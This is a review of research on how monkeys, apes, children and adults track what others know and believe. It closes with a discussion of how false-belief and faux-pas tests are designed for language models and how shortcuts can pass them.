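In the first experiment, with 148 monkeys, the experimenter watched the apple move from one box to the other. A screen then blocked his view of both boxes while the apple moved back to the first. He reached into the box where he had last seen the apple, the box where it now was, or the walled-off box. The monkeys' looking times did not differ reliably between the three reaches.

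This design was flawed because the experimenter stared at the walled-off box while the apple moved back, which might have suggested to the monkeys that he was interested in it. A second experiment, with 121 monkeys, removed that cue and made the third box an even less sensible choice. The experimenter watched the box flip open, saw that it was empty, and watched it close. The screen then hid him completely from the monkey while the apple moved back. The monkeys still did not look longer when he reached into the box he had just seen to be empty.

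The table shows what different kinds of observer should do in the second experiment.

| Observer | Reach to where he last saw the apple | Reach to where the apple is | Reach to the box he saw was empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks what he believes | Short look | Long look | Long look |
| Uses only the facts | Long look | Short look | Long look |
| Expects either of the two boxes the apple has been in | Short look | Short look | Long look |
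| Has no prediction | No difference | No difference | No difference |

The monkeys matched the last row. The third experiment tested whether the three boxes had merely confused them. This time, the experimenter watched every movement of the apple, and the 150 monkeys did distinguish between his reaches. Their looking time dropped much more steeply from the last familiarization trial to the test when he reached for the apple than when he reached into the other sliding box or the walled-off one (p < .001 for both comparisons).

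The experiment with the fully informed experimenter shows that monkeys can form an expectation about three boxes, but it isn't a perfect control. It involved no screen, so the monkeys had less to follow, and the researchers analysed each experiment separately without directly testing whether the results differed. In the earlier two-box study, though, monkeys kept their expectation despite a screen and a moving box, so the screen alone is less likely to have been the problem. Unexpectedly, in the second experiment, the monkeys that would see a reach to the apple's real location lost interest faster than the others before the test, although all the groups had seen much the same events. Royka and colleagues think this may have happened by chance.

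If monkeys make no prediction, saying only that they fail false-belief tests leaves out the most informative part, which is how they fail. An observer can also fail by confidently expecting the experimenter to go to the apple, or by expecting him to guess. An observer who expects a guess can expect it to be wrong fairly often, and would be surprised if the guesser found one apple among fifty boxes on the first try. The knowledge-only predictor in the key scene, which gave each box a probability of 1/3, was this kind of observer. The monkeys seem to assign no such probabilities. Royka and colleagues suggest that making no prediction may serve an animal better than making a confident one that is wrong, and they do not regard it as evidence that primates' social understanding is simple.

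Their results also suggest that a monkey can lose more than one link when an agent misses a single change. The experimenter saw that the third box was empty, and nothing happened to that box afterwards. A monkey that kept a separate record for each fact should still have linked him to that fact, and so should have ruled out the third box. Royka and colleagues propose that once an agent's view differs from the monkey's own, the monkey drops everything it had recorded about what the agent was aware of. If so, awareness relations are even less like a list of known facts than Martin and Santos supposed. This would also explain why monkeys do well with agents that see everything and so badly with agents that miss a single event.

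The evidence on monkeys is mixed. In 2020, Hayashi and colleagues reported that macaques looked in advance towards the place where an agent with a false belief would go. Much of the evidence for belief tracking in apes also comes from this measure, called anticipatory looking.

### Evidence that apes track beliefs

Krupenye and colleagues (2016) showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans short videos while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) describes the scenes, which the team designed to hold an ape's attention. In one, a person in a gorilla suit hits a human trainer and hides in one of two haystacks. In the other, the same character steals an object from the trainer and hides it. The trainer sees the first hiding place. The character or the object then changes place, either before or after the trainer leaves, and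 disappears from the scene while he is away. When he comes back, he approaches the middle, between the two places.

Neither place now holds the target the trainer is looking for, so an ape that only looked at the target's real location would have no reason to prefer one place to the other. About a quarter of the roughly 40 apes looked at neither place. Of the 29 that remained in the analysis, most looked first at the place where the trainer wrongly thought the target was.

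The main rival explanation for the looks is again the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. Heyes suggested that general processes of attention and memory might explain them instead. The researchers answered her with a control experiment that used an inanimate version of the scene, but the search rule was harder to exclude.

Kano and colleagues tried to rule this out by first giving 47 apes experience with a cloth barrier. From a distance the barrier always looked the same, but close up it was opaque for 23 apes and see-through for the other 24. All the apes then watched the same video, in which an actor sees someone hide an object in a box and then goes behind a similar barrier. While he is there, the object is moved to a second box and then taken away. An ape that knew the barrier as opaque should expect the actor to search the first box, whereas one that knew it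 as see-through should assume he saw the object being taken away.

Seventeen apes looked at neither box. Among the other 30, those that had experienced the barrier as opaque spent more of their time looking at the box where the actor had last seen the object (p = .019), while those that knew it as see-through showed no preference. The two groups also differed from each other (p = .033). But the groups did not differ in where they looked first. Seven of 13 apes in the opaque group looked first at the box where the actor had last seen the object, which is no better than chance. The 2016 study had relied on first looks, so the two studies support each other less strongly than their conclusions suggest. Kano and colleagues reply that looking time has also been more consistent than first looks in human studies, and that their apes repeated a looking-time bias that the earlier study had found in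 one of its conditions.

Since both groups watched the same actions, the simple rule about searching can't explain why their looking differed. But a longer rule could, if the apes had learned that one barrier blocks a line of sight and expected people to search where they last had a clear line to the object. Kano and colleagues accept this possibility, though such an ape would still be applying its own experience of the barrier to someone else. They also take seriously Apperly and Butterfill's proposal that a simple system can register where an agent last encountered an object without representing a belief. Such a system would correctly predict what an agent does when an object changes place, but should fail when the agent is wrong about *which* object something is. Kano and colleagues call for tests involving mistakes about identity.

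*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) avoids the problems of interpreting looks by measuring which box apes open to help a human. The 34 apes first learned to unlock boxes for a human. In the test, an experimenter put an object in one box, and an assistant moved it to the other while the experimenter was either watching or out of the room. The experimenter then tugged at the first box, now empty, but couldn't open it. The apes could unlock either box for him. If he thinks the object is still in the first box, he presumably wants the object, so it is more helpful to open the other box. If he knows the object has moved, he must want the empty box for some other reason.

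Apes unlocked the box with the object in 76.5% of trials when the experimenter had a false belief about where it was, and in 53.1% when he had seen it moved (p = .015). They got a grape whichever box they chose, so the test trials could not have taught them the right answer.

An ape might have passed by reasoning that someone who doesn't know where his object is must be looking for it, without considering what he believed. Buttelmann and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 29 of the same apes and added a condition in which the experimenter never saw where the object went. The apes opened the box with the object in 72.0% of trials when he had a false belief, but in only 50.1% when he was ignorant (p = .027). If the apes had only reasoned that ignorant people search, the two figures should have been about the same.

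The condition in which the experimenter knew everything is hard to interpret. He tugged at a box he knew to be empty, yet the apes opened the two boxes about equally often, as they did when he was ignorant. Buttelmann and colleagues suggested that apes may find it hard to work out why anyone would want to open an empty box, and noted that 16-month-old infants had also chosen at random in this condition. Two years later, Horschler and colleagues thought the result raised doubts about whether the apes had understood the condition. Tomasello, who took part in both studies, has since argued that an ape could succeed in such tasks by tracking only what the agent has seen. This account would also explain the ignorance condition, because the experimenter had never seen the object in the box he was tugging.

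These studies make it likely that apes keep some record of where an agent last saw an object after it has moved, which monkeys in most studies do not. It is less clear whether this amounts to attributing a belief. In all of the studies an object changed place, and apes would expect the same action whether they tracked what the agent last saw or what he believes. In earlier competition studies, apes also failed to exploit a rival's mistake. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that working for food distracted the apes in those studies. Royka and colleagues suggest that some representations may guide an ape's attention, and so its eyes, without being strong enough to support a prediction. This explains the results from the videos better than the results from the boxes that apes unlocked.

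### Pointing for an ignorant partner

None of these studies shows an ape informing another individual because that individual doesn't know something. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) tested for this with three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. A bonobo sat across a table from a human partner and watched a second person hide food under one of three cups. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it. During the hiding, a barrier between the partner and the cups either had a window through which he watched or was solid and blocked his view. The second person then removed the barrier. Whether or not the partner knew where the food was, he waited ten seconds, looked over the cups twice and wondered aloud where it was.

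Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind, mixed with easier trials that had no barrier. The odds that a bonobo pointed were about 3.4 times as high when the partner had not seen the hiding (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.3, p = .004). The bonobos also pointed sooner (p = .005), and usually at the right cup. In a further test, Nyota pointed more when an ignorant partner was there than when nobody was, so his gesture was not just a reach for the food. Townrow and Krupenye concluded that bonobos can represent a partner's ignorance in some form and act on it, while keeping their own knowledge of where the food is.

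Crockford and colleagues (2012) had already found that wild chimpanzees gave more alarm calls about a snake when groupmates nearby did not know about it. The groupmates' behaviour or the caller's own fear might have explained those calls, but the bonobo study controlled for both.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to change what the partner did, but deny that they needed to think of him as ignorant. They ask the reader to imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key outside near a window, as a stranger walks past. The prisoner doesn't know what the stranger knows, but still has reason to bang on the window and point at the key, because that might help and there is no reason to expect the stranger to pick it up otherwise. A bonobo could point for the same reason. It would expect a partner who saw the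 food being hidden to find it, so it wouldn't need to do anything. If the partner hadn't seen, the bonobo would have no expectation about what he would do, and would point because it wanted the food.

This is the distinction between expecting a guess and expecting nothing, applied to communication. An observer that expects its partner to choose each cup with probability 1/3 has a reason to point, and so does an observer that has no idea what its partner will choose. Townrow and Krupenye tried to rule out a related explanation, that bonobos point by default and hold back only when they detect knowledge in their partner. They noted that the bonobos rarely pointed in the familiarization trials. But the partner had watched the hiding in those trials, so bonobos that hold back for knowledgeable partners would have pointed rarely there anyway.

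Royka and Santos propose tests to distinguish the two observers. An ape that represents ignorance should expect an ignorant person to look for information, and should be surprised if he picks the right one of 50 hiding places on his first try. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye argue that the bonobos may well have predicted that the partner was unlikely to find the food, and that this fits better with other evidence that apes can track beliefs. But they concede that their experiment alone can't exclude the other reading, and they endorse the proposed tests. They also suggest that the accounts may be right about different species, with monkeys tracking only awareness and apes able to track ignorance and simple beliefs.

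Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, raised a different objection, that the bonobos could have learned what to do from rewards. In the familiarization trials, the partner watched the hiding and then handed over the food without the bonobo pointing. The trials with a window looked much the same, so the bonobos may have carried on as before. With a solid barrier, a bonobo that didn't point could expect food only about one time in three, and that alone might teach it to point. The bonobos might also have learned from years of contact with people that pointing tends to get them food. Tauzin and colleagues had earlier tested apes and infants on a task that neither group had practised. Both groups adjusted how they pointed, but only the infants did so to inform someone who lacked information.

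Townrow and Krupenye's published reply addresses Royka and Santos, not Tauzin, but their original paper answers part of his case. They found no sign that the bonobos' behaviour changed during the test. This counts against learning from the missed rewards, but not against learning beforehand. In response to Tauzin's own negative result, they argue that apes need a setting in which an informed partner will help without prompting, because in most experiments with humans an ape gets food by pointing clearly. That is a fair criticism of the earlier task, but the familiarization that creates such a setting also gives the bonobos the experience that Tauzin objects to. If an ape met a solid barrier for the first time with a new partner and pointed on that first trial, its pointing would be harder to explain by reward.

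In a study published in *Science* in February 2026 and described in *a bonobo tracks imaginary juice*, Amalia Bastos and Krupenye found that Kanzi could keep track of pretend juice and tell real grapes from pretend ones. This bears on one part of the claim, because keeping a pretend situation apart from the real one takes decoupling, as attributing a false belief does. But Kanzi had to track what he and the experimenters were pretending, not what someone else had failed to see.

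## What human children and adults track in others

Children, unlike apes, eventually learn to talk, so researchers can ask them what someone knows or thinks. Researchers studying infants, like those studying monkeys, must rely mainly on where their subjects look. The results from the two methods match fairly well for knowledge but poorly for belief.

### From six months to four years

Phillips and colleagues begin their account of development with six-month-olds, who usually assume that someone who reaches for object A rather than object B prefers A and will reach for it again. Luo and Johnson (2009) found that infants drop this assumption if something blocks the person's view of B, presumably because reaching for A is weak evidence of a preference if she didn't know B was there. In a study by Vouloumanos and colleagues (2014), a woman showed that she preferred one of two objects. Six-month-olds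 later expected a second person to hand her that object if the second person had watched her choose, or if she made a speech sound, but not otherwise.

Infants take longer to learn to separate another person's experience from their own. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes experiments in which an adult excitedly asks for a toy without saying which one. When 12-month-olds knew all three toys, they chose the one the adult had not seen. MacPherson and Moore then made the choice harder by including one toy new only to the infant and another new only to the adult. The 13-month-olds handed over the toy that was new to them, while the 19-month-olds chose the one that was new to the adult.

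Toddlers use the word "know" before they use "think", often to admit that they don't know something and get someone to tell them. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) describes an eye-tracking study of how well they understand the two words. Two cartoon characters each indicated a different box, and a narrator said that one "knows" the hidden object is there and the other "thinks" it is. At both 27 and 36 months, children looked more at the knower's box before the narrator asked where the object was. After the question they preferred the other box, though less strongly, so they could tell the words apart but may not have known how to use the difference. Older children who are asked what someone "thinks" often answer as if asked what she knows. They may deny, for example, that Maxi thinks his chocolate is in the cupboard,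 because it isn't there.

At about age three, children can say whether someone knows what is in a closed container based on whether that person has looked inside. They typically don't answer false-belief questions correctly until four or later, though those questions are also harder in other ways.

Wellman and Liu (2004) developed a scale that compares how the same children perform on several such tasks. In studies using it, most children pass the knowledge task before the false-belief task. According to Phillips and colleagues, this order also holds for deaf children, autistic children and children in several non-Western cultures.

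But the order varies for another task on the scale, called "diverse beliefs". The child guesses which of two places a lost cat is in, hears that a character thinks it is in the other one, and says where the character will look, without ever learning where the cat is. American and Australian children tend to pass this task before the knowledge task, whereas Chinese and Iranian children tend to pass the knowledge task first. The order that holds across cultures is therefore knowledge before *false* belief. The diverse-beliefs task is easier partly because the child hears what the character thinks and has no known fact to set aside. A child might pass simply by repeating the place the experimenter named.

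### The dispute over infants

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) challenged the view that children start to attribute false beliefs at about four. They showed 15-month-olds an actor who left a toy in one place and did not see it move to another. As *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* explains, the infants looked longer when she searched where the toy now was than when she searched where she had left it. If they expected her to act on a false belief, children can track beliefs almost three years before they can answer questions about them. Other laboratories soon reported similar results with other methods, a few of them in infants under one.

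Many later attempts to repeat these findings failed. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* repeated one of the most influential studies of anticipatory looking with 160 infants aged 25 months, and found no sign that they anticipated the actor's behaviour from her false belief. The infants did not reliably anticipate her actions even in the warm-up trials, which did not involve false beliefs, so the method may not have been able to detect belief tracking at all.

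Kulke and Rakoczy (2018) reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies and found that failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones, whatever the method (cited in Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, *Action Anticipation Based on an Agent's Epistemic State in Toddlers and Adults*). Some of the partial replications resemble the results with monkeys: participants anticipated correctly when the agent knew where the object was, but looked equally at both places when she had a false belief. An observer that could tell only whether the agent knew where the object was, and not what she believed, would do the same. A newer looking task with several trials had yielded evidence that young children implicitly track false beliefs, but Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022) did not reproduce the original above-chance result when they repeated the task with a large sample.

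Toddlers in Woo's research did take helpers' false beliefs into account when choosing between them. In *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, Woo (2022) argues that most earlier studies gave toddlers little reason to care what the agent believed, because she was a stranger acting for her own benefit. Beliefs matter more in judging how people treat each other. For example, throwing away a bag with someone's lunch in it is cruel if you know the lunch is there, but an honest mistake if you think the bag is empty.

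### A bear, a mouse and two exits

Schuwerk and colleagues set out the plan for ManyBabies 2, a collaboration that includes researchers who ran the original infant studies and others who failed to replicate them. The group decided to start with the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance, which nobody had yet tested with anticipatory looking.

Participants watched a cartoon in which a mouse runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hides in a box at one of the two exits. A bear chasing the mouse follows it into the tunnel. In four warm-up trials, the bear saw where the mouse hid, and both toddlers and adults tended to look at the correct exit before the bear came out.

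In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either saw all of this, apart from a short absence when nothing happened, or left after the mouse entered the tunnel and returned after the mouse was in the second box. The bear then went into the tunnel and the picture froze for four seconds.

Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) released the results as a preprint under the same title, with data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The table shows how the toddlers and adults divided their looking between the two exits in the first test trial. The figures were calculated from the statistical models in the full manuscript, which Zimmer includes in her dissertation.

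| Participants | Looking at the mouse's exit when the bear knew where it was | Looking at the mouse's exit when the bear did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults looked at the mouse's exit about 20 percentage points less when the bear was ignorant (95% credible interval 15 to 26). They also looked more at the wrong exit than at the right one, so they did not simply expect the bear to guess. With only two options, they may have used the shortcut of assuming that someone who doesn't know will get it wrong.

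Toddlers, in contrast to adults, looked about 10 points more at the mouse's exit when the bear was ignorant (3 to 17). Neither their age nor how well they had anticipated in the warm-up trials explained the difference. While the mouse changed boxes, adults often glanced back and forth between it and the bear, but toddlers mostly watched the mouse, so they may not have noticed what the bear could see. That would explain similar looking in both conditions, but not why toddlers looked more at the mouse's exit when the bear was ignorant.

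The paper suggests that toddlers may have been bored in the knowledge condition, because it was the fifth trial in a row in which the bear watched the mouse hide. It also considers a much more flattering explanation, that toddlers understood the bear's ignorance and expected the mouse to give it a hint so the game could go on. It presents no direct evidence for this.

The result is a problem for both sides of the dispute over infants. If a cartoon that reliably draws toddlers' eyes to a character's goal doesn't show that they distinguish knowledge from ignorance, failing to find belief tracking with a similar cartoon is weak evidence that they can't track beliefs. But Phillips and colleagues call the evidence that infants understand how knowledge affects action "uncontroversial", and the largest study of the question did not find the expected effect in children three or four times as old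 as the youngest infants they cite. The earlier studies used other measures and may well be right, but the evidence for the early part of the developmental order is less secure than the evidence for the difference between three- and four-year-olds.

### How adults judge what others know and think

If people attributed knowledge by first attributing a belief and then checking it, they should be quicker to judge what someone thinks than what she knows. Phillips and others tested this in 2018. Participants read about someone who was right about a fact, had no view on it, or believed something incompatible with it. They then judged, as quickly and accurately as they could, whether that person "knows" it or "thinks" it. They were faster to judge what she knows than what she thinks, whether the correct answer was yes or no. French speakers showed the same pattern, even though the French word for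 "think" is more common than the word for "know", so familiarity with the words probably doesn't explain the difference.

Part of the delay might come from how people use the word "thinks". Saying that Anna thinks the bank is open usually suggests she might be wrong, so a participant who has just read that Anna is right may hesitate before agreeing. This less easily explains why participants were also slower to deny that someone thinks something. The results therefore count against the view that people attribute knowledge by first making a slower judgment about belief. However, the participants gave quick answers about short stories, so the results don't show how people follow what a partner knows as events unfold.

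People also sometimes attribute knowledge without attributing belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013) asked participants about Kate, who has studied hard for a history exam but isn't confident she remembers when Queen Elizabeth died. She decides to "just guess" and correctly writes 1603. The vast majority said Kate knew the date, but only a small minority said she believed it. Phillips and colleagues take this as evidence that attributing knowledge doesn't depend on attributing belief.

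Nagel's explanation is that Kate does believe the date, but participants miss this because belief is harder to recognise than knowledge. If so, the case is not evidence against the standard view that knowing something entails believing it, but it still suggests that people can recognise knowledge without first recognising belief.

Turri and Buckwalter (2017) asked participants whether a character in a story knew something. They also asked whether it was true, whether the character thought it was true, whether she had good evidence for it, and whether she should base a decision on it. Judgments about whether it was true and whether she should act on it best predicted whether participants said she knew it. Judgments about whether she thought it was true did not improve the prediction once the analysis included the other judgments.

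### Automatic perspective taking

Other experiments test whether adults track what someone else sees or believes even when they have no reason to. Samson and colleagues (2010) showed participants a room with dots on two opposite walls and a figure facing one of them. Participants reported how many dots they themselves could see. They made more errors when the figure could see a different number, as though they couldn't help registering what it saw.

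Critics argue that the figure may simply draw attention to the wall it faces, much as an arrow would. Later experiments have supported both sides. Even if participants register what the figure sees, the experiment doesn't show that they attribute knowledge to it. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no study of automatic theory of mind that had directly tested for any of the four marks of knowledge.

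The evidence that adults track beliefs automatically is weaker still. The best-known study, by Kovács and colleagues (2010), seemed to show that an irrelevant character's belief influenced participants' responses. When Phillips and colleagues (2015) corrected a problem with the timing of an attention check, the effect disappeared. A few other studies do support automatic belief tracking, but several find that tracking beliefs requires effort. Dungan and Saxe (2012) had participants predict where a person would look for an object while the participants did a second task. They made systematic errors when the person had a false belief about where the object was, but not when the person knew.

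Research on autism offers some support for treating tracking knowledge and tracking belief as separate abilities. In one eye-tracking study, autistic participants' eye movements differed from other people's when a character had a false belief, but not when the character knew the facts. Young autistic children have some trouble with questions about knowledge, but more with questions about belief.

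### Learning from someone who knows more

Phillips and colleagues think knowledge attribution comes first because its main function is to help people learn from others. An observer can learn nothing from someone who knows only what she already knows, or less. The most important case for her is therefore a better-informed person, whom she can represent as knowing something she doesn't.

In the false-belief task, the child knows where the chocolate is and Maxi doesn't, so the child has nothing to learn from him about its location. A child who often depends on adults for information may have much more practice with people who know more than she does.

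This account makes sense of the four marks of knowledge. If someone knows a fact, the observer can add it to what she believes, because what people know is true. It rarely matters to her whether they saw it, heard it or worked it out. Excluding lucky true beliefs seems useful too, because having been right by luck is a poor reason to trust someone next time. But Nagel points out that a person who is right by luck informs others just as accurately on that occasion. In Nagel's view, the advantage of recognising knowledge is that the observer doesn't have to check the facts separately.

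Infants use better-informed people as sources of information. Behne and colleagues (2012) hid an object in one of two boxes without letting infants see which, and the infants searched the box that the experimenter then pointed to. In another study, 12-month-olds pointed more when an adult was likely to tell them something new than something they already knew. The pointing of 16-month-olds also depended on how competent the adult had shown herself to be, which suggests that they wanted accurate information and not just a reply. By age three, children use what others know to decide whom to ask for help.

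Some evidence also suggests that very young infants rely too much on other people's views. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, a 2025 study of infants' pupils and gaze, nine-month-olds seemed to expect an object to be where another person falsely believed it was, though this error did not help them predict where the person would reach. Infants of 18 months remembered where the object really was, whatever the other person believed. The researchers suggest that this bias helps young infants learn from others and fades as they become better able to act for themselves. If so, infants may begin learning from others before they clearly separate another person's view from the facts.

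These studies show that infants use what others know to learn, but they don't show that learning is the primary function of knowledge attribution. The same ability helps an infant judge what someone prefers or which toy an adult wants, and a chimpanzee can use it to take food its rival hasn't seen. Learning best explains one part of knowledge attribution, the ability to represent others as knowing more than oneself.

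### What kind of knowledge comes first

Phillips and colleagues have good evidence that young children track more than what others have seen. Infants draw the same conclusions about what someone knows from what that person hears as from what they see. In an experiment with 15-month-olds by Träuble and colleagues (2010), an agent faced away from a ball but tilted a ramp by hand so that the ball rolled to a new place. The infants treated her as knowing where it had gone, although she could only have inferred it. Three- to five-year-olds even overestimate what people learn from senses other than sight, and may assume that someone who has only touched a toy knows its colour, a mistake they would not make if they tracked only seeing.

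The charge is stronger against early success on *belief* tasks. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* asks whether children might be following a simple rule that seeing means knowing. If they also assume that people who don't know will get things wrong, they will correctly predict, without considering what Maxi believes, that he goes to the empty cupboard.

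Fabricius and colleagues (2010) used a story in which this rule gives the wrong answer. While Maxi is out, his sister takes his chocolate from the red cupboard, eats some, considers putting it in the green cupboard, and then puts it back in the red one. Maxi still believes, correctly, that it is in the red cupboard. Children aged four to six, who are old enough to attribute knowledge, failed to predict that he would look there. When other researchers changed a story like this slightly so that the character knew where the object was, children had no difficulty.

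Phillips and colleagues use this result to argue that children represent knowledge and not just true belief. It also casts doubt on the age at which children are usually thought to start attributing beliefs. If some four- and five-year-olds pass the standard task by assuming that ignorant people make mistakes, they may not attribute beliefs until later. This would widen the gap between attributing knowledge and attributing belief, which would support the claim that children attribute knowledge first.

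Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, agree that children begin by tracking something like knowledge, but doubt that it is knowledge in the adult sense. Whether someone knows a fact can depend on how she thinks of the things involved. In their example, Eve sees Clark Kent enter a house, and she knows that Superman is inside only if she knows that they are the same man. Children generally don't understand this until about four, around the same time they come to understand false belief. Children who do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on the other.

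Rakoczy and Proft therefore distinguish a basic form of knowledge attribution, which tracks whether someone has had access to a fact, from a full form that also tracks how that person thinks of it. Only the basic form comes before belief attribution. This fits the developmental evidence better than the unqualified claim that knowledge comes before belief, because the tasks that three-year-olds pass require them to judge only whether someone has found something out. The basic form is also enough for most of the learning that Phillips and colleagues describe, since an infant can follow an informed adult's point to a box without considering how the adult thinks of its contents.

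It is less clear whether adults keep using the basic form alongside the full one. Rakoczy and Proft propose a test with the same kind of timed questions that Phillips and others used in 2018. If quick judgments about knowledge rely on the basic form, people should lose their speed advantage when deciding whether Eve knows that *Superman* is in the house. Under time pressure they should also confuse that question with whether she knows that Clark Kent is there. If they kept their speed advantage and did not confuse the two questions, that would favour Phillips and colleagues' view that adults have a single ability to attribute knowledge.

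## Question-and-answer tests of theory of mind in language models

Researchers can give Maxi's story to a language model much as they give it to a child, because the story and the question are already in words. They can't watch where a model looks or what it reaches for, so its answer is usually the only evidence. A child is also probably hearing the story for the first time, whereas a model's training data may include many versions of it, some with the answer. Much of the disagreement over these tests is about how to tell whether a model is tracking what the characters believe or repeating a familiar pattern.

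### How a written item works

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,513 multiple-choice questions of 46 types, most of them adapted from tests that psychologists use with people. In one false-belief scene, Xiaogang and Xiaoming find a cabbage in a handbag, near a briefcase and a backpack. Xiaoming leaves, and Xiaogang moves the cabbage to the backpack. The model has to choose where each of them will look for the cabbage when Xiaoming comes back, and where each thinks the other will look. The options are the backpack, the briefcase, a plastic bag and the handbag.

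The researchers compare the letter the model gives with an answer key. They ask each question five times with the options in different orders and average the results, because models sometimes favour an option for its position in the list. A model that guessed would score 25%.

The question about Xiaogang is a control. He moved the cabbage himself, so he will look in the backpack, where it is. A facts-only predictor gets this right but also predicts that Xiaoming will look in the backpack. The other three questions all have the same answer, the handbag, so together they are less informative than they seem. A model that always named the place where the characters first found the object would get three of the four right without tracking anyone's beliefs. The sample item for unexpected contents has the same pattern. If the other scenes follow these examples, this shortcut scores 75% on both kinds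 of task.

In a well-designed set of items, every shortcut fails on at least one item. Suppose Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and the question is what she thinks is in it. The table shows how four ways of answering would do on this item and three variations.

| Item | Right answer | Name the contents | Name what the label says | Always say "chocolate" | Work out what Sam has seen and read |
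|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque bag of popcorn, labelled "chocolate" | Chocolate | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Reversed: opaque bag of chocolate, labelled "popcorn" | Popcorn | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| True belief: opaque bag of popcorn, labelled "popcorn" | Popcorn | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Transparent bag of popcorn, labelled "chocolate" | Popcorn | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

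The reversed version detects a model that has memorised one answer, and the true-belief version detects one that assumes every such story involves a mistake. Neither detects a model that simply answers with whatever the label says. Detecting that requires an item in which Sam has a better source of information than the label.

Researchers also write new stories, since a model may have memorised published ones. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe this worry, known as data contamination, as a main criticism of early results. New wording only solves part of the problem, because a model can learn from old stories that when a character leaves and an object moves, the answer is the object's first location, and apply this pattern to a new story. Later models may also train on the new stories once researchers publish them.

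### The transparent bag

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, circulated a paper in early 2023 suggesting that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. For the version published in 2024, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks. Each consisted of a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief stories, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, solved 20%.

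This scoring is strict, since a model choosing at random between two answers would solve one task in 256 on average. If a model gets each story right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it solves a task with probability p⁸. GPT-4's 75% of tasks then corresponds to about 96% of stories, and GPT-3.5's 20% to about 82%. Errors within a task are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how much the choice of score affects the apparent gap between two models.

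Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, had responded to the first version in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag of popcorn is transparent, but the label still says "chocolate". GPT-3.5, which had passed the original item, answered that Sam thinks the bag is full of chocolate. It also failed when a trusted friend told Sam what was in the bag, and when Sam had filled the bag herself.

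All of these changes turn a question about a false belief into a question about knowledge. Sam can see the popcorn, so she knows it is there, and answering correctly doesn't require representing a mistaken view. A predictor that tracked only knowledge would pass this item and fail the original. GPT-3.5 passed the original and failed this item, attributing a false belief to someone who knew the facts. Its results therefore look quite unlike those of the rhesus macaques, which did best with people who had seen everything. Besides missing what Sam knew from sight, GPT-3.5 also missed knowledge that came from a friend or from her own actions.

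Ullman concluded that the models probably did not have theory of mind. He also argued that a few clear failures should count for more than a high average score, since a system with theory of mind should not fail a test just because the bag in it is made transparent.

In reply, Pi and colleagues examined why models fail the altered items. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues found that many errors came from a poor grasp of the physical situation. When they spelled out that a transparent bag lets Sam see what is inside, many of the errors disappeared. Keller and Eisenmann find this plausible, because a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag.

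This reply places the failure at a different step. In terms of the Bayesian model of the student looking for lunch, Pi and colleagues' evidence suggests that the models often misjudged what Sam perceived but could work out her belief once told what she saw. That is a reason not to conclude that they cannot represent beliefs. It does little to reassure anyone forecasting how the models will behave, because usually nobody will tell them what a partner can see.

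Other changes had similar effects. Van Duijn and colleagues (2023) found that large models such as GPT-4 passed the original version of a second-order Sally–Anne test, which asks what one character believes that another believes, but did not always pass reworded versions. These results concern models from 2023, so they are now useful mainly for showing how to design test items. A test that includes the opaque bag but not the transparent one can't distinguish a model that tracks what Sam can see from one that reads labels.

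### Committing to a speaker's ignorance

Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people on a wider set of tests, including false belief, irony, hints and faux pas. GPT-4 matched people on false belief and outperformed them on irony. As with other tests taken from earlier work, some of the items may have been in the models' training data.

GPT-4 did badly on faux pas tests, in which a character says something hurtful without realising it. In an example from Tong and colleagues, Xiao Wang tells a classmate that his mother works in the school cafeteria. Xiaofang then walks over and remarks that the women who work there look scary. To see this as a faux pas, a reader has to conclude that Xiaofang didn't know Xiao Wang's mother worked there. One question in the test Strachan and colleagues used asked directly whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, and the right answer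 was always no.

GPT-4 could usually tell that the remark was hurtful, but it often would not say that the speaker was ignorant, answering that the story did not settle the question. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. Its earlier errors came from not committing to a conclusion that the evidence supported but did not prove.

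Llama 2, a model from Meta, had the opposite problem. It scored higher than people on the original question, but when Strachan and colleagues changed the stories so that the speaker probably did know, it still tended to answer that the speaker didn't. Its bias towards attributing ignorance gave it full marks on the original test because the correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know. That test had the same flaw as a false-belief test without true-belief controls.

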